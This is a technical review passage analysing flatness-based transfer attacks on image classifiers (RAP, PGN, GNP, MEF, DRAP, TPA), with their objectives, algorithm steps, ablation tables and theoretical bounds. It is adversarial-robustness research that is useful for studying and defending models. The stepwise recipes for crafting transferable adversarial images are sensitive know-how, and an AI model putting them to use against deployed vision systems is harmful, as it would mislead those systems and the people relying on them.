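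The broad peak is better only when the shift exceeds about 0.23. For smaller shifts, the sharp peak's extra height outweighs its steepness. Niu and colleagues likewise argue that real attacks need a loss that is high as well as flat.

The gradient cannot tell the two summits apart, because it is zero at both. The difference appears only at neighbouring points. At a distance of 0.1 from the summit, the slope is 8 on the sharp peak and 0.4 on the broad one. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, therefore define flatness over all points $x'$ within a radius ξ of $x$. Their worst-case and average-case measures are

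$$\hat R^{(n)}_\xi(x)=\max_{x'}\big\|\nabla^nJ(x')-\nabla^nJ(x)\big\|_2,\qquad \bar R^{(n)}_\xi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big\|\nabla^nJ(x')-\nabla^nJ(x)\big\|_2 .$$

With $n$ = 0 (zeroth order) the formulas compare losses, and with $n$ = 1 (first order) they compare gradients. A low value means a flat region, so the formulas really measure sharpness. For ξ = 0.3, the two summits give:

| Measure | Sharp peak | Broad peak |
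|---|---|---|
| Zeroth order, worst case (largest drop in loss) | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| Zeroth order, average case (mean drop in loss) | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| First order, worst case (steepest slope) | 24 | 1.2 |
| First order, average case (mean slope) | 12 | 0.6 |

All four measures rank the broad peak as flatter, but attacks based on them can end at different peaks. Maximising the average loss within 0.3 favours the sharp peak, by 8.8 to 7.94, while maximising the lowest loss within 0.3 favours the broad one, by 7.82 to 6.4. Which choice is better depends on how high the loss must be to change the victim's answer. If the victim errs whenever the loss exceeds 7.5 and every shift up to 0.3 is equally likely, the broad summit works every time, and the sharp one, despite its higher average, works five times in six.

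The second derivative does differ at the summits themselves, where it is −80 and −4. With many pixels, the corresponding quantity is the trace of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of all second derivatives. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) works with this curvature and criticises earlier flatness attacks for regularising only the gradient. Neighbourhood averaging already acts on the trace, however. For uniform noise of small radius ρ at each pixel,

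$$\mathbb{E}_r[J(x+r)]\approx J(x)+\frac{\rho^2}{6}\operatorname{tr}H(x),$$

so the average loss includes a penalty for sharp summits. With ρ = 0.3, the formula gives exactly the mean drops of 1.2 and 0.06 in the table.

Zeroth-order and first-order flatness can also differ. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses the term "deceptive flatness" for areas that are flat yet sharp, and argues that an attack should flatten the gradient to avoid them. As an extreme example, the loss $8+0.05\sin(200x)$ never varies by more than 0.1, but its slope reaches 10. If the victim's loss were a shifted copy of this one, the ripples would hardly change the loss of a finished adversarial example. They could still misdirect the attack while it builds the example, since each step depends on the slope.

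### Reverse adversarial perturbation

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) aims for worst-case flatness of the loss. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, ask for an example whose worst neighbour still has a high loss. For an untargeted attack, the problem is

$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_n} J(x^{adv}+n,\,y).$$

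The perturbation $n$ is "reverse" because it works against the attack and tries to restore the correct answer. Each iteration solves the inner problem approximately and then takes one step on the outer one:

1. Start with $n=0$ and repeat $n\leftarrow n-\alpha_n\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x^{adv}+n,y))$ until the steps add up to the radius $\varepsilon_n$.
2. Compute the gradient at $x^{adv}+n$, and move $x^{adv}$ by α in the direction of its sign.

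The attack then discards $n$ and starts the next inner loop from zero. RAP also combines easily with input transformations. The outer gradient uses the transformed image, and the inner loop uses the untransformed one.

In most settings, the radius is 16 brightness units and each inner step moves 2, so the inner loop takes eight steps. The full attack runs this loop in each of its 400 iterations, for a total of 3,600 gradient evaluations per image.

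Qin and colleagues noticed that RAP did slightly worse in the first iterations than the attack it was added to, but overtook it later. They therefore start the inner loop only at iteration 100, which improved the final result in their preliminary tests and reduces the number of evaluations to about 2,800. They suggest that robustness to bad neighbours is not worth pursuing while the example barely fools the surrogate. The inner loop may also do harm at that stage, because it makes an image that the surrogate still classifies correctly even easier to classify, so the gradient comes from a point farther from the decision boundary.

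When RAP's radius $\varepsilon_n$ equals the attack's budget of 16, the neighbourhood of every permitted example includes the clean image. The lowest loss in the neighbourhood can therefore never exceed the clean image's loss, so no example can have the uniformly high loss around it that RAP is designed to find. The smaller radius of 12, which Qin and colleagues use for some untargeted attacks, avoids this problem only for pixels that have moved more than 12 units. Since RAP cannot succeed by solving its stated problem, its success must come from the gradients at the neighbours that its inner loop reaches.

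To test whether RAP finds flat regions, Qin and colleagues moved finished adversarial examples in a random direction and plotted the surrogate's loss. The curves were flatter with RAP than without it for all four attacks they tried. This test shows typical curvature, but RAP's objective concerns the worst direction, which a random draw in hundreds of thousands of dimensions almost never finds. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* later extended RAP by computing a separate reverse perturbation for each of several surrogates.

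### From the worst neighbour to a gradient penalty

RAP needs an inner loop because the worst neighbour has no exact formula. For a small radius $r$ it has an approximate one. With $g$ as the gradient at $x$, the loss at $x+n$ is about $J(x)+\sum_i n_ig_i$. If no $n_i$ may exceed $r$, the lowest value is $J(x)-r\|g\|_1$. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of $n$ instead, it is

$$\min_{\|n\|_2\le r}J(x+n)\approx J(x)-r\,\|g\|_2 .$$

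So, to first order, seeking a good worst neighbour means penalising the length of the gradient. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, start from a penalty of this kind, which they call penalizing gradient norm (PGN). Since the gradient vanishes at any summit, they penalise the largest gradient nearby:

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\Big[J(x^{adv},y)-\lambda\max_{x'\in B_\zeta(x^{adv})}\|\nabla J(x',y)\|_2\Big]$$

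Here $B_\zeta(x^{adv})$ is the set of points within ζ of the adversarial example. With ζ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, the sharp summit in the two-peak illustration scores 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 7.6 and the broad one scores 8 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 7.88, so the penalty reverses their order.

To avoid another search for the largest gradient, Ge and colleagues draw a random neighbour $x'$ and use it for both terms, so the objective becomes $J(x')-\lambda\|\nabla J(x')\|_2$. This changes PGN's goal from a worst case to an average over random neighbours, but Qiu and colleagues classify it as a worst-case method on the basis of its original objective.

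To climb the new objective, the attack needs its gradient. Write $g'$ for the loss gradient at $x'$ and $H$ for the Hessian there. Differentiating the length of $g'$ with respect to pixel $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x'_j}\sqrt{\sum_i g_i'^2}=\frac{\sum_i g'_iH_{ij}}{\|g'\|_2},$$

and the gradient of the whole objective is therefore

$$g'-\lambda H\frac{g'}{\|g'\|_2}.$$

For a 299 × 299 colour image, $H$ has about 72 billion entries. The formula needs only the product of $H$ with one vector, however, and that product describes how the gradient changes along the vector's direction. Two gradients a short distance $h$ apart are enough to estimate it. Let $v=-g'/\|g'\|_2$ be the direction of steepest descent, and let $g^*$ be the gradient at $x'+hv$. Then

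$$Hv\approx\frac{g^*-g'}{h},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g'+\lambda Hv\approx(1-\delta)\,g'+\delta\,g^*,\quad \delta=\frac{\lambda}{h}.$$

The penalty becomes a weighted mix of the gradient at the sampled point and the gradient slightly downhill from it. At $x$ = 0.9 on the sharp peak, the slope is 8 and the second derivative is −80. With $h$ = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the penalty coefficient λ is 0.025, and the exact formula gives 8 + 0.025 × 80 = 10. The mix gives the same result, since the slope downhill at 0.85 is 12 and the mean of 8 and 12 is 10.

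In this case the penalty strengthens the pull towards the sharp summit, because the slope shrinks as the attack approaches the top. RAP also pulls the attack towards the sharp summit. From 0.95, with a radius of 0.3, its worst neighbour is at 0.65, where the slope still points that way. Both objectives rank the broad peak higher, but neither moves an attack off a sharp peak it is already climbing. The penalty opposes the climb only at the foot of a peak, where the loss curves upwards and each step makes the slope steeper, so any steering towards flat regions has to happen there. In *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, Tao, Peng and Wang (2026) also penalise low-loss points along the path to the optimum.

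The same approximation raises a difficulty for the flatness account. A gradient taken a short distance $h$ uphill is roughly the gradient of $J+h\|\nabla J\|_2$, which rewards steepness. Yet NI-FGSM and gradient-guided sampling both compute their gradients uphill, and both improve transfer, at least to normally trained victims. This does not refute the account, because their jumps are too long for the approximation to be accurate, but downhill gradients are very unlikely to be the only kind that helps.

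### PGN step by step

The full attack combines this mix with random sampling and momentum. It begins with the clean image, a momentum total $g_0$ = 0 and the usual step size α = ε/T. In every iteration it does the following:

1. Set the average gradient $\bar g$ to zero.
2. Draw a random point $x'$ within ζ of the current image and compute its gradient $g'$.
3. Step downhill from it to the point

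$$x^*=x'-\alpha\,\frac{g'}{\|g'\|_1},$$

and compute the gradient $g^*$ there.

4. Add $\frac1N[(1-\delta)g'+\delta g^*]$ to $\bar g$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $N$ samples.
6. Update the momentum total with $\bar g$ and take a sign step, exactly as in MI-FGSM.

The standard settings are $N$ = 20, δ = 0.5 and ζ = 3ε (48 brightness units). At δ = 0.5, PGN gives $g'$ and $g^*$ equal weight, so each iteration takes a plain mean of 40 gradients from 20 pairs of points. Ten iterations take 400 gradient evaluations, about a seventh as many as RAP needs. Transfer was lowest at $N$ = 1, rose quickly up to $N$ = 12 and increased only slightly after that, much as in other sampling attacks.

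### GNP takes the second gradient uphill

Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *GNP Attack*, derive almost the same rule without any sampling. Gradient norm penalty (GNP) penalises the gradient at the current image $x$. Its second gradient $g_2$ comes from a point uphill, at a distance $r$ in the direction of the first gradient $g_1$, and enters with a negative weight:

$$(1+\beta)\,g_1-\beta\,g_2,\qquad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{r}$$

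On any parabola, GNP and PGN's mix give exactly the same value when β = δ and $r=h$. With both weights at 0.8 and both distances at 0.05, for the sharp peak at 0.9, GNP gives 1.8 × 8 − 0.8 × 4 = 11.2 and PGN gives 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.2.

PGN and GNP differ when the loss is irregular. PGN averages two gradients with positive weights, so their fluctuations partly cancel. GNP subtracts one gradient from the other, which amplifies any fluctuation they do not share. Suppose the two gradients had a cosine similarity of only 0.05, as assumed earlier for gradients at different steps. An equal mix would then raise the similarity with their common component from 0.22 to 0.31, whereas GNP's standard weights of 1.8 and −0.8 would lower it to 0.12. GNP therefore needs its two points to be close together. Its standard step of $r$ = 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, keeps them close if the length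 is Euclidean, because a typical pixel then moves by less than a hundredth of a brightness unit.

Wu and colleagues computed examples on ResNet-50 for 5,000 images and tested them on ten other normally trained networks. These are the average success rates:

| Budget ε | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with GNP | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with GNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.7% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 38.5% | 52.1% |
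| 16 | 48.4% | 65.1% | 62.7% | 79.0% |

For I-FGSM with GNP at ε = 16, the paper reports an average of 67.1%, but the ten individual results average 65.1%. All attacks ran for 100 iterations, which took 200 gradient evaluations with GNP and 100 for the baselines. Long runs tend to hurt plain I-FGSM, so its baseline may be weaker than it would be with fewer iterations. This objection applies less to MI-FGSM, where the gain is still 13 to 16 points.

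In their ablation at ε = 8, Wu and colleagues found that the gain was fairly steady for any β between 0.6 and 1.6 and that the step length had little effect. The GNP algorithm as printed computes both gradients from the clean image in every iteration, so implementing it literally would move the image in the same direction throughout, as in FGSM.

Ge and colleagues also tested their two-gradient mix without random sampling, and it gained much less than GNP. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ten iterations, the mix raised average success on three normally trained victims from 25.1% to 29.6% for I-FGSM and from 48.7% to 54.9% for MI-FGSM. At the same budget, GNP gained about 16 points with either attack. The two groups used different surrogates, weights and numbers of iterations, and their results don't show which difference explains the gap.

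### What the ablations show about PGN

Ge and colleagues checked the finite-difference estimate by comparing it with the exact Hessian term. They added the penalty to I-FGSM, computed examples on Inception-v3 and timed each attack on 1,000 images:

| Penalty | Success on Inception-v4 | Average over four victims | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 30.1% | 52 s | 1,631 MiB |
| Exact Hessian term | 39.2% | 40.5% | 470 s | 7,887 MiB |
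| Finite difference | 37.9% | 39.2% | 96 s | 1,631 MiB |

The estimate keeps nearly nine-tenths of the gain, takes about a fifth of the time and needs no extra memory. Ge and colleagues give the exact version a theoretical complexity equal to the square of the number of pixel values, but their measurements show that their program avoided this. The full matrix would fill about 270 GiB at four bytes per entry, so the program must have computed the product directly, presumably by differentiating twice, a standard technique that doesn't build the matrix.

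It is less certain that the penalty caused the 11-point gain on Inception-v4. The penalised objective uses a random neighbour, so the two lower rows apparently include random sampling, while the first row does not. The table has no attack that samples a random neighbour with λ set to zero. Without sampling, the mix raised I-FGSM's success on Inception-v4 by only five points.

Another ablation happens to provide better evidence. In the full attack, Ge and colleagues shortened the finite-difference step from 0.00627 (1.6 brightness units, written on the 0 to 1 scale) to 0.0001 and then to 0.00001:

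| Difference step | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00627 | 91.6% | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| 0.0001 | 86.4% | 84.6% | 82.6% |
| 0.00001 | 85.3% | 85.0% | 82.4% |

Transfer fell with a shorter step, even though a shorter step should make the estimated derivative more accurate. This is presumably because δ stayed at 0.5. The penalty weight λ equals δ times the step, so a shorter step reduces the penalty as well as the error. Testing the effect of accuracy alone would require keeping λ fixed by raising δ as the step shrinks.

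With a negligible step, PGN uses the mean gradient over 20 random neighbours, with momentum. This attack succeeds on about 85% of images against Inception-v4, compared with 51.0% for MI-FGSM in Ge and colleagues' main results. Random sampling therefore accounts for most of PGN's advantage on this victim, and the downhill gradients add about six points. This doesn't fit Ge and colleagues' explanation of the fall, which is that the two gradients become so similar that PGN degrades to MI-FGSM.

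That six-point gain requires 20 extra gradient evaluations per iteration. The fair comparison would be an attack with 40 independent random points, which Ge and colleagues do not report. Their results barely changed beyond 12 samples, which suggests that 20 more random points would add less than 20 downhill ones. The downhill step itself therefore probably helps against normally trained victims. The ablation with shorter steps does not include adversarially trained victims.

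### How far apart the two gradients are

The theorem behind PGN and the printed algorithm do not agree on the length of the downhill step. The theorem divides the gradient by its L2 norm, and the algorithm divides it by its L1 norm. With 268,203 pixel values, the choice changes the distance between the two points enormously. The table also includes the mean absolute value, a scale that NI-FGSM's code probably uses as well:

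| Gradient divided by | Typical change per pixel value, in brightness units |
|---|---|
| L1 norm (the algorithm) | 0.000006 |
| L2 norm (the theorem) | 0.003 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.6 |

The literal L1 version cannot have produced the published results. It changes each pixel by an average of 0.000000023 on the 0 to 1 scale, an amount that 32-bit arithmetic rounds away for every pixel brighter than mid-grey. The two gradients would be almost identical at the standard setting, so shortening the step further could not have lowered transfer by six points.

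Either of the other scales could have produced them, but PGN would be a different method under each. Dividing by the L2 norm gives a total Euclidean distance of 1.6 units, short enough for the difference of two gradients to approximate a derivative. Dividing by the mean absolute value gives a distance of at least 829 units. Since λ is δ times this distance, the nominal penalty would be more than 500 times as strong. The two gradients would then come from clearly different images, and averaging them would be better described as neighbourhood sampling with half the points placed downhill.

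Ge and colleagues report that perturbations computed with the exact Hessian product and with the finite difference have an average cosine similarity of 0.90. This favours a short distance between the two points used in the finite difference, although both versions also contain the plain gradient $g'$, which makes them similar even if the estimate is poor. An implementer has to choose the scale explicitly and should report the distance in brightness units.

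### Maximin expected flatness

Qiu and colleagues argue that worst-case and average-case methods fail in opposite ways. A worst-case method follows extreme points, which may change at every step, so the attack oscillates. An average-case method follows the dominant gradient of its surroundings and may settle on a mediocre plateau.

Their evidence comes from running four attacks for 100 iterations on 100 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim. After attack success levelled off, the cosine similarity between gradients at successive updates was 0.10 to 0.25 for the two methods they class as worst-case, RAP and PGN, and 0.38 to 0.88 for the two they class as average-case.

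Averaging alone could produce much of that gap. If any two single gradients have a similarity of 0.05, two independent means of 20 gradients have a similarity of 0.51, even without a plateau. But PGN also averages over samples and is still in the low group, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation. The similarity of successive gradients shows how steadily an attack moves, and an attack can move steadily without being stuck on a mediocre plateau.

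Maximin expected flatness (MEF), their own attack, combines the two criteria. It looks for the worst neighbourhood instead of the worst point, and judges each neighbourhood by its average loss. Written out with an outer radius ξ and an inner radius γ, the objective is

$$\max_{x^{adv}\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ \min_{x'\in B_\xi(x^{adv})}\ \mathbb{E}_{x''\in B_\gamma(x')}\big[J(x'',y)\big].$$

Setting γ = 0 gives RAP's objective, and setting ξ = 0 gives the blurred loss of the neighbourhood-averaging attacks. On the two smooth peaks, ξ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 give scores of 6.27 and 7.81, close to RAP's 6.4 and 7.82. The inner average matters when the surroundings are irregular. Suppose a broad hill has a pit 5 deep and 0.02 wide. RAP's inner minimum would include the full depth of 5, although a small shift would take the example out of the pit. The pit would lower an average over a window 0.2 wide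 by only 0.5.

Solving this objective directly would be more expensive than RAP, because each candidate neighbourhood needs its own set of samples. Two shortcuts reduce the cost:

- **Neighbourhood conditional sampling** uses gradients to steer the search towards neighbourhoods with a low loss. RAP finds its bad neighbour with an inner loop of several steps, and purely random sampling would rarely find one.
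- **Gradient balancing optimisation** reuses gradients between the outer stage, which updates the image, and the inner stage, which locates the bad neighbourhoods.

Qiu and colleagues say that the reuse halves the computation, which is plausible given how PGN works. PGN computes one gradient at each sample to find the downhill direction and another at the downhill point. An attack that already has a usable direction from an earlier stage can skip the first, which would reduce PGN's 400 evaluations to 200. The drawback, as in variance tuning, is that the direction was computed for an earlier image. But MEF uses the old gradient only to choose where to sample, so an outdated direction leads to a less well-chosen neighbour, while the new gradient is still computed afresh there.

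Qiu and colleagues report that MEF's success rate is 4% higher than PGN's with half the computation and 8% higher with equal computation. Both comparisons are between complete attacks, so they do not separate the effect of the objective from that of the sampling or the reuse.

MEF searches in the opposite direction to gradient-guided sampling, whose uphill samples matched or beat neighbourhood conditional sampling in Niu and colleagues' tests. Seeking out bad neighbours is therefore a workable way to choose where to compute gradients, but not clearly the best.

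## Whether flatness explains transfer

RAP, PGN and MEF all rest on the same argument:

1. Around an adversarial example, the victim's loss looks like the surrogate's loss moved slightly to one side.
2. At a flat maximum, a small sideways move hardly lowers the loss.
3. Penalising the gradient norm, or raising the loss of the worst neighbour, leads the attack to a flat maximum.
4. These changes to the attack therefore improve transfer.

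In most published tests these attacks transfer better than MI-FGSM, but possibly for reasons other than flatness. Ge et al. and Qiu et al. both concede that the theoretical link between flatness and transfer is still missing.

### Victims as shifted surrogates

The idea of a shifted surface comes from training, where a network's loss on test data, plotted against its weights, should look much like its loss on training data. Surrogate and victim do not come from a common source, so their loss surfaces may differ in any way at all. If $J$ is the surrogate's loss and $J'$ the victim's, then

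$$J'(x)=J(x)+D(x),$$

where $D$ is whatever difference there is between the two models. If the victim's loss really is a shifted copy, $J'(x)=J(x+s)$, then $D(x)=J(x+s)-J(x)$, which is small wherever the surrogate's loss is flat over the distance $s$. Otherwise, flatness puts no limit on $D$. If the victim's loss lacks a hill that the surrogate's has, an example in the middle of that hill will fail however broad the hill is.

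The idea that a victim's loss surface is a shifted copy of the surrogate's fits adversarially trained victims worst. Adversarial training makes the loss rise less within the perturbation budget, and shifting a steep surface cannot make it less steep. The idea is more plausible when the surrogate and victim have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs.

### Flat ground also has to be high

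Ge and colleagues' central assumption is that, for any small radius ζ and any two adversarial examples made from the same image, the example with the smaller maximum gradient norm within ζ of it tends, with high probability, to transfer better.

The assumption that flatness explains transfer ignores how high the loss is. A clean image that the surrogate classifies confidently has a very small gradient, so it lies on flat ground, but it is not adversarial. The same problem affects examples that do fool the surrogate. Other things being equal, an example that leaves the true class a probability of 0.4 has a gradient about 0.6 times as long as one that leaves it almost none, so the weaker example would be measured as flatter. A fair comparison therefore needs examples with about the same loss.

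Ge and colleagues tested the assumption that flatter examples transfer better by adding the penalty to I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, which raised average success by 5.3 and 7.2 percentage points. They take this as strong validation. However, the test compares attacks that differ in other ways, since the penalised version also samples a random neighbour and computes a second gradient, so it doesn't isolate the effect of flatness. A more direct test would take many finished examples from a single attack, group them by loss, and check whether the flatter ones in each group fool more victim models.

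Their other evidence is a set of plots of the surrogate's loss around finished examples, along two random directions. The loss is visibly smoother around PGN's examples than around those of other attacks. The main comparison uses two randomly chosen images. Another five images include three on which PGN's example transferred and the other attacks' examples did not. Selecting images by outcome makes the plots useful illustrations but weak evidence that flatness and transfer are correlated. As with the similar plots for RAP, random directions reveal little about the worst point nearby.

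### The best weight for the second gradient

PGN mixes the gradient at each random neighbour with the gradient at a point slightly downhill from it, in proportions 1 − δ and δ. At δ = 0 the penalty disappears and only neighbourhood averaging with momentum remains. Ge and colleagues found that transfer rose with δ and peaked at 0.5.

They present this sweep as a graph, but PGN with a very short difference step is almost the same attack as δ = 0. On Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, it kept about 86% of PGN's improvement over MI-FGSM, so neighbourhood averaging does most of the work. (ResNet-101 is left out because PGN's success on it differs between the two experiments, 81.2% in one and 89.1% in the other.)

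The peak at 0.5 has a simple explanation that does not involve flatness. When two gradients are equally noisy, an equal mix cancels the most noise. Suppose that all 40 gradients in a PGN step have the pairwise cosine similarity of 0.05 assumed earlier. The similarity of their weighted mean with the common component would then be:

| δ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity with the common component | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

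This explanation requires the two points in each pair to be far enough apart for their gradients to differ, which depends on how the code scales the downhill step. If only averaging helps, δ = 0 and δ = 1 should work equally well, but if the flatness penalty is useful, δ = 1 should work better, because it is the only one of the two that uses downhill gradients. Ge and colleagues discuss the peak but not the two ends of the sweep.

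They also added the equal mix to six existing attacks without PGN's random sampling. Computed from their results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average gains in percentage points are:

| Attack | Gain on normally trained victims | Gain on adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| EMI-FGSM | 3.5 | 1.5 |
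| RAP | 7.3 | 4.6 |

The downhill gradient helps every attack in the table, but it adds only 1.3 points to MI-FGSM on adversarially trained victims, while the full PGN attack beats MI-FGSM there by 40 points. Nearly all of that advantage must come from the sampling, or from the sampling and the mix working together.

RAP gains the most, which is hard to reconcile with the flatness argument. RAP already searches for flat regions, so a second method of finding them should help it less. The two methods may flatten the loss at different scales, or RAP may just benefit from averaging, which it otherwise lacks.

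### A neighbourhood three times the budget

PGN transferred best to normally trained victims at a sampling radius of ζ = 3ε, or 48 brightness units. Transfer to adversarially trained victims was still rising at that radius, and the radius had to exceed 4.5ε before transfer fell on every victim.

Such a neighbourhood is hard to call local. The clean image differs from the adversarial example by at most 16 units in any pixel value, while a typical random sample differs from the adversarial example by about 28 (root mean square). PGN therefore computes most of its gradients at points farther from the adversarial example than the clean image is.

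At this radius, a high flat region as PGN's original objective defines it cannot exist. Let $a$ be the adversarial example and $x$ the clean image. Whenever ζ is at least ε, the whole straight line from $x$ to $a$ lies inside the neighbourhood of $a$. The loss has to climb from $J(x)$ to $J(a)$ along that line, so its slope must somewhere be at least the average slope:

$$\max_{x'\in B_\zeta(a)}\|\nabla J(x')\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{J(a)-J(x)}{\|a-x\|_2}.$$

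The higher the loss at the example, the larger the maximum gradient nearby must be. At best, the objective can produce a loss that rises steadily from the photograph to the example, rather than a plateau. In practice, PGN avoids this conflict between high loss and flatness because it samples random neighbours, which almost never fall close to the line between the photograph and the example.

The wide radius makes more sense as a setting for neighbourhood averaging. GRA, which has no flatness penalty, did best at 3.5ε. Blurring the loss over such a distance removes all but its broadest features. Gradients of the blurred loss may point in directions that other models share, whether or not the attack ends in a flat region.

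### A bound on transfer from many surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues supply some of the missing theory in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. They minimise a measure of how badly an attack fails, so their flat minima correspond to the flat maxima above.

Let $R_T(a)$ be the average failure of example $a$ over all possible victims, $R_S(a)$ its average failure over all surrogates of the kinds that the attacker uses, and $\hat R_S(a)$ its average failure on the $K$ surrogates actually in hand. The proof splits the failure on victims into two parts:

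$$R_T(a)=\big[R_T(a)-R_S(a)\big]+R_S(a).$$

A measure $D$ of the discrepancy between the victims and the surrogates limits the part in brackets. For $R_S(a)$, Zheng and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes theorem, a result from learning theory about how far performance on a sample can differ from performance on the whole population. The complete bound is

$$R_T(a)\le\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(a+e)+\frac{D}{c_1}+c_2r+E_K.$$

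The first term is the failure at the worst neighbour within distance ρ. It is low only if the example works and its surroundings are flat. The number $r$ is an upper bound on the example's failure over the surrogate population, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that must jointly satisfy a condition, and $E_K$ accounts for having only $K$ surrogates. If the attacker draws these surrogates independently from one distribution, the theorem holds with any chosen probability below 1.

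In this bound, flatness only helps an example that works on the $K$ available surrogates to work on other surrogates from the same distribution, such as networks that the same training recipes could have produced. The step from surrogates to victims depends on $D$, which is the same for flat and sharp examples. In the simplest version, $D$ is the largest difference between average failure on victims and on surrogates, over all examples that fool the surrogates well enough. No single example's difference can exceed the largest one, so this part of the bound is true almost by definition and does not explain why some examples transfer better than others.

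The numbers are also too large for a practical guarantee. With $d$ pixel values and a probability η that the bound fails,

$$E_K\approx\sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\log K/d}\big)^2\Big)+\log\frac K\eta}{2(K-1)}},$$

leaving out some smaller terms. For a single surrogate, $K-1$ is zero and the bound gives no information, yet that is the setting of most of the experiments on flatness. For 200 surrogates, 268,203 pixel values and ρ = ε, this term alone is about 15, although the failure rate cannot exceed 1. It would take about 47,000 surrogates to bring it down to 1. Increasing ρ also reduces it, but then the worst neighbour comes from a larger region. The bound is better read as a list of things that could matter than as a guarantee for any particular attack.

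### Testing the two parts of the bound

Zheng and colleagues based an attack called DRAP on the bound. It uses 200 surrogates, made up of 40 versions of each of five networks, saved during fine-tuning. The five networks differ in architecture and training, but successive versions of one network are related, so they are not the independent draws that the theorem assumes. Unlike RAP, which uses one bad neighbour for all surrogates together, DRAP finds a separate one for each surrogate in turn and then updates the image.

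The tests used 31 victims and a budget of ε = 4. Removing the search for bad neighbours had these effects:

| Victims | With the search | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained convolutional networks | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Normally trained transformers and related designs | 42.6% | 36.3% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional networks | 24.9% | 24.1% |
| Adversarially trained transformers and related designs | 20.2% | 20.0% |
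| All 31 | 46.1% | 43.6% |

This is a better test of local flatness than PGN's, because the inner loop moves each pixel by at most 0.5 units, an eighth of the budget. Flatness at this scale adds 2.5 points overall, with the largest gain on normally trained transformers and almost none on adversarially trained victims. Both sides of the comparison use 200 updates, but the search raises the number of gradient evaluations per image from 200 to about 1,075. A fairer baseline would use the extra 875 for something else, such as averaging. The gain fell to 1.1 points when the attack resized and padded its inputs.

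To test the discrepancy part, they removed one family of surrogates at a time and measured success on victims from the same family. Success fell by 32.5 points for normally trained convolutional networks, 7.4 for normally trained transformers, 1.2 for adversarially trained convolutional networks and 3.6 for adversarially trained transformers. Halving a family made little difference, so having some surrogates from the victim's family matters more than having many. DRAP makes one update per surrogate, so removing a family presumably also shortened the attack.

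The choice of surrogates matters far more than flatness on normally trained convolutional networks. The two matter about equally on normally trained transformers, where surrogate choice accounts for 7.4 points and flatness for 6.3. Neither has much effect on adversarially trained victims, and attack success stays at or below 25% even with both.

How DRAP searches for flatness also matters. When Zheng and colleagues replaced its separate bad neighbours with one shared by all surrogates, as in RAP, average success was 43.9%, almost the same as DRAP without any search. The shared version did better than DRAP on normally trained transformers, at 47.0%, and worse on the other three groups. It also updates the image differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

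### The argument that flatness is not enough

In 2024, Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, challenged the belief that flatter adversarial examples necessarily transfer better. They also start from the difference $D$ between the victim's loss and the surrogate's, but they bound it for one pair of models, averaged over images. With $u$ as the perturbation, their upper limit on the average of $D(x+u)^2$ has three parts:

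- **Difference on clean images.** This part grows with the gap between the two models' losses, and between the gradients of those losses, at the clean image.
- **Slope.** This is proportional to $\|u\|_2^2\,\|\nabla J(x+u)\|_2^2$, with the gradient taken on the surrogate at the finished example.
- **Curvature.** This is proportional to $\|u\|_2^2\sum_i|\partial^2J(x+u)/\partial x_i^2|$, again on the surrogate.

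They use "flatness" to mean a small slope at the example itself. Curvature enters the bound separately, so an example can be flat in this sense and still have a large bound. They illustrate this with the function $\sin(x^2)$. At its peak, $x = 1.25$, the slope is zero but the second derivative has magnitude 6.28. The sum of slope and curvature is smallest at about $x = 0.81$, where the slope is 1.28 and the curvature is zero.

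The argument is sound, but it does not apply to the kind of flatness that PGN and RAP optimise for. Both attacks define flatness over a neighbourhood, and a sharply curved peak is not flat over a neighbourhood. Fan and colleagues describe earlier gradient penalties as acting only at the example itself, which is true of GNP but not of PGN's objective. Their attack, TPA, penalises the average gradient norm at random points around the example and estimates the Hessian product from two gradients. Its objective is very close to PGN's. Their theory therefore mainly supports measuring flatness over a region.

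An upper bound also cannot show that flat examples transfer badly. A large bound only means that the difference between the two models might be large. And this bound holds under assumptions that restrict it:

- The probability density of natural images and its gradient are both bounded, and adversarial examples are less probable than natural images.
- The loss on the surrogate is at least as high as on the victim.
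- The surrogate is a ResNet-like network made of linear layers and ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero.
- The squared length of the perturbation is small.

The last condition fails in the usual setting. At ε = 16, a perturbation of a 299 × 299 colour image can have a squared length of about 1,056, with pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale.

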